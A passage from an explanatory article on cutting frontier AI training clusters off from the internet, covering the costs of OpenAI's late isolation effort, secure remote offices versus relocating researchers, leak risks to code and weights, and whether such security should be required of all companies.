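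Not all of this was due to network isolation. The August pause also gave OpenAI time to expand its monitoring, and the company held back the largest run partly to gather evidence that its models would behave as intended. The figures are better evidence of how disruptive it is to add isolation late. Thousands of researchers had built their work around live connections, and OpenAI had to find and replace those connections while its most important projects waited. A company that designed its cluster without live connections would avoid much of the migration, though its researchers would still have to work without them.

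Outsiders often underestimate how hard it is to disconnect models from the internet. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that almost every post they wrote on X drew five to ten replies asking why the company didn't simply disconnect its models. The engineer answered that training depends on many resources and tools, but thought the problem could be solved, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. A month later, OpenAI announced that it had done much of what those people had asked for.

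### Moving researchers to the data centre

A full air gap would require more than an offline copy of the web, because researchers could no longer connect from ordinary offices and homes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean putting research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

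The SL5 Task Force's draft would avoid the relocation by connecting secure remote offices to the data centre over encrypted links, so a researcher in San Francisco could use a cluster in Iowa. Adler is therefore right only about the strictest kind of air gap, where no cable leaves the building. Under the draft, researchers would still have to give up working from home, leave their phones outside and accept thorough vetting. If getting in and out of the secure rooms took each of 1,000 researchers 20 minutes a day, the company would lose the equivalent of about 42 full-time employees. That would probably still cost much less than persuading 1,000 scarce specialists to move to a remote data centre, or losing those who refused.

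Remote offices pose a greater risk to the code than to the weights, because the weights can stay at the data centre. Each new office adds people and rooms from which the code could leak. Moving everyone to one site would reduce the number of rooms, but not the number of people who can read the code.

Adler's doubt about a company acting alone is harder to answer. Rosen also expects stronger isolation to slow AI development, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind rivals that don't. Harjas argues that a lead is worth little if a state can steal the result, and that companies should not push ahead until they can withstand such an attack. But a company can't be sure that its rivals will wait too. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". If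 a requirement applied to all of them, all would face some delay and each would fall less far behind its domestic competitors, but the requirement would not bind developers in other countries.
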